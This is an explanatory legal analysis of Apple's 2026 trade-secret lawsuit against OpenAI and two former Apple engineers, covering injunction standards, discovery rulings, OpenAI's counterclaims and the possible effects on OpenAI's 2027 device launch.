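The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. A metal-finishing recipe might qualify if nobody could work it out from the finished metal, but the shape of a phone on sale would not, because competitors can see it.

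A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly, for instance by theft or by breaking a duty of confidentiality. Using or disclosing such a secret without consent is also misappropriation. Developing the same thing independently is legal, as is taking apart a product bought in a shop.

Apple could win its claim about Liu's downloads without proving that they influenced an OpenAI product, because improper acquisition is enough. It would probably need proof of use to win large damages or block a device. Apple also has to connect OpenAI to what its employees did. An employer can be liable for what employees do as part of their jobs, so the two sides will probably argue over whether Liu was acting for OpenAI or for himself.

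Apple is also suing Tan and Liu for breaking their employment agreements, which cover confidential information even if it doesn't qualify as a trade secret. Liu's agreement includes an arbitration clause with an exception for preliminary injunctions, so Apple is seeking only preliminary relief against him in this lawsuit.

**Preliminary injunctions.** To get a court order before trial, Apple normally has to show four things:

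1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money could not make good later.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favors an order.
4. The order would be in the public interest.

Federal courts in California sometimes accept a somewhat weaker case on the first point if the hardship clearly falls on the side asking for the order.

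Trade secret cases often meet the second requirement because a competitor can't forget a secret it has learned. OpenAI's defense that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets helps Apple meet the third requirement for a narrow order, because an order not to use those secrets would then hardly burden OpenAI. OpenAI can respond that, for the same reason, the order is unnecessary.

**California law protects people who change jobs**, which limits what Apple can ask for. California courts refuse to enforce most non-compete agreements and reject the argument that a new job would inevitably lead someone to reveal secrets. The federal act also forbids injunctions that stop a person from taking a job. It allows conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, and the person's knowledge alone isn't enough.

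Apple therefore can't have Tan removed from OpenAI's hardware team just because he knows how Apple makes iPhones. Its complaint asks the court to award damages and to order the defendants to stop using Apple's secrets, return its property and preserve evidence. Mark Lemley, the law professor who called the hiring itself legal, still said the complaint could become "a very big case", according to Stanford Law School.

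OpenAI could also argue that Apple waited too long to sue, letting OpenAI invest in hardware for two years. A lawyer quoted in IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI* (2026) considers this argument "very weak", partly because continuing misconduct restarts the clock.

### From the injunction motion to OpenAI's promise

On 3 August, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI, Tan and Liu from acquiring, using or disclosing its confidential information. It also asked for documents on a fast schedule and for sworn testimony from both men, two other OpenAI employees and company representatives, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the injunction would also bar OpenAI from soliciting Apple's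 information. That could change how OpenAI interviews Apple employees. OpenAI filed its response on 31 August, according to Axios.

On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents faster than usual and called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Apple also won access to testimony from OpenAI employees but didn't get everything it requested, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026).

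At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. But he called Apple's proposal for a forensic inspection of every device and file store containing its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the inspections would cover only a small number of people, since OpenAI had "a few bad apples" rather than 400. This limit matters for OpenAI's schedule because a search of all its engineering systems could take up much of its hardware staff's time while they prepare a product for manufacture.

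*OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily agreed at the hearing not to use the disputed information while the case continues. OpenAI also agreed to make forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). A forensic image is an exact copy of a device's storage, which can include traces of deleted files. Making the copies preserves evidence but doesn't by itself let Apple read them. Fourteen people are about 3.5% of the roughly 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI.

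OpenAI's promise not to use Apple's trade secrets doesn't show that it has them, although AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) treats the promise as close to an admission. A company can promise not to use something it doesn't have, especially when a judge seems about to order the same thing. Individual employees may also have kept Apple files that OpenAI never used.

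Later in October, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). The recruitment records could be important evidence of whether the interviews were ordinary. If OpenAI routinely warned candidates not to bring confidential material, its defense would look much stronger.

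### Has the judge issued an injunction?

It is unclear whether Davila has issued a preliminary injunction. In late November, Apple told CBS News that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information", according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The same article, citing 9to5Mac, says only that Apple has requested an injunction.

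Davila may have turned OpenAI's promise into a court order. Apple could then truthfully say that he had ordered OpenAI to stop, even if he never ruled on the disputed motion. Alternatively, he may have granted the injunction after the hearing. OpenAI could face penalties for breaking either order, but an order it accepted would not necessarily mean that Davila had found Apple likely to win.

Federal rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail. Apple's five categories are far too broad to meet that requirement, so the companies would need a much more specific list, which the court would probably keep confidential. That list matters more to OpenAI's engineers than whether the order came from a ruling or an agreement.

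OpenAI had also asked Davila to dismiss the lawsuit. The case still has a trial date, so he evidently has not dismissed all of it.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets, threatening suppliers that work for both companies and setting a "trap" for departing employees. According to Inquisitr, the alleged trap is that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, makes it hard to separate personal from work material when they leave, and can then accuse almost anyone of keeping its files. OpenAI also says Apple keeps accessing those accounts after people leave. OpenAI, Tan and Liu had already objected that the lawsuit relied on unauthorized monitoring of Liu's personal messages. Apple says in its complaint that the messages were on laptops it owned.

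The theft claim concerns the employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI. In October, OpenAI told the court that this person had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It now suggests that the employee may have joined OpenAI to steal documents. Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case, which it says is about deliberate theft and "not about inadvertent retention".

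The trap argument could help people who left with Apple files by accident. It also fits some of Liu's published messages, in which a colleague copies work files out of his personal iCloud account. But it wouldn't excuse downloading files from Apple's network weeks after leaving. Proof that Apple took OpenAI's secrets wouldn't clear OpenAI either, since both companies could be guilty.

Apple's claim about suppliers is the most relevant to the launch. Apple says in its complaint that OpenAI has engaged the assembler Foxconn and the component makers Luxshare and Goertek, all of which also work for Apple. Whatever the court decides, a supplier might turn down work from OpenAI to protect its much larger business with Apple. The damages or other remedies OpenAI wants were not immediately known.

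### What each outcome would do to a 2027 launch

If OpenAI only has to keep its promise, or if an injunction repeats it, the launch can go ahead as planned as long as the devices contain nothing of Apple's. If they do, the delay depends on what OpenAI has to replace:

- **A metal finish** would need new samples, durability tests and perhaps another supplier. This might take from several weeks to a few months.
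- **A factory test** copied from Apple would not be part of the product itself, so OpenAI could write its own and probably lose little time.
- **A battery or power circuit** would be harder to change late, because engineers might have to redesign the circuit board and repeat safety tests.

The earliest reported shipping date for the speaker is February 2027, so it could still launch that year even after a delay of several months. The phone is at greater risk because Liu worked on iPhone electronics and Apple's list includes display and touch technology that a speaker without a screen doesn't need. If mass production of the phone is due in the first half of 2027, a redesign could easily push its launch into 2028.

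OpenAI has already had to change its plans because of another lawsuit, a trademark case brought by IYO, a maker of wearable technology. In April 2026, an injunction barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for its devices while that case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). OpenAI could keep developing the devices under another name. An order against one manufacturing process likewise need not stop a whole product, though replacing the process would take more work than changing a name.

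A ban on sales would be much more serious. Courts in trade secret cases sometimes keep a product off the market for about as long as the stolen information shortened its development. If Apple's secrets had saved OpenAI six months, a ban of that length could delay a launch from mid-2027 to the end of the year. Davila would need good evidence that the product depended on the secrets. Apple hasn't made any such evidence public, so a ban before the trial looks unlikely.

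If the speaker goes on sale in the first half of 2027, customers will have it before a jury hears the case. That would increase OpenAI's financial risk, because Apple could claim profits from the sales that its secrets made possible. A verdict for Apple could lead to damages and a permanent injunction, though probably not before late summer or autumn. For willful misappropriation, the court can add up to twice the ordinary damages, so an award of $100 million could grow to $300 million. In exceptional circumstances, the court can let a company keep using a secret in return for royalties.

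The companies could also settle. OpenAI is preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, and Claims Journal reports that the dispute has made those plans less certain. This gives OpenAI a good reason to pay Apple, change its interviews or let an outside expert check its designs. Apple has less reason to hurry, since a delay mainly hurts its competitor. A settlement would probably make a delayed launch less likely, unless Apple insisted on a delay as one of the terms.

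If OpenAI wins, the legal threat to its devices would largely disappear, but its engineers would still have lost time to the case. Suppliers might also remain wary of working with the company.

### Does the case involve Glass Imaging?

Apple's complaint doesn't mention Glass Imaging or camera technology. The only cameras it mentions are security cameras at Apple's buildings and its suppliers' factories. News reports about the later filings don't mention either subject, but they cover only part of those filings.

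The absence of camera technology from Apple's complaint is only weak evidence that Apple has no concerns about it. Apple wrote the complaint two months before news of the purchase came out, so it may not have known about the deal. The complaint's list of component technologies is also open-ended, and Apple could add camera secrets if it finds evidence that someone took them.

Still, Glass Imaging probably faces less legal risk than the rest of OpenAI's hardware group. Glass Imaging's founders had left Apple by 2019, years before the alleged interviews and downloads. The company also spent about seven years developing its own lab and software, and dated code and measurements from that period would help show that it worked independently.

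The deadline for suing may also help OpenAI. Under the federal act, a company generally has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have. Glass Imaging was publicly discussing its software's performance on iPhones in 2023, so Apple might struggle to explain why it noticed a problem only after OpenAI bought the company. Apple could still argue that OpenAI's own use began with the purchase.

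The greater risk may come from the camera engineers whom OpenAI hired from Apple more recently, some of whom may know about cameras that Apple hasn't released. If they work with Glass Imaging's team, OpenAI will need to keep Apple's secrets out of GlassAI and record who contributed what. Otherwise, it may find it hard to prove that a new version of the software doesn't use those secrets.
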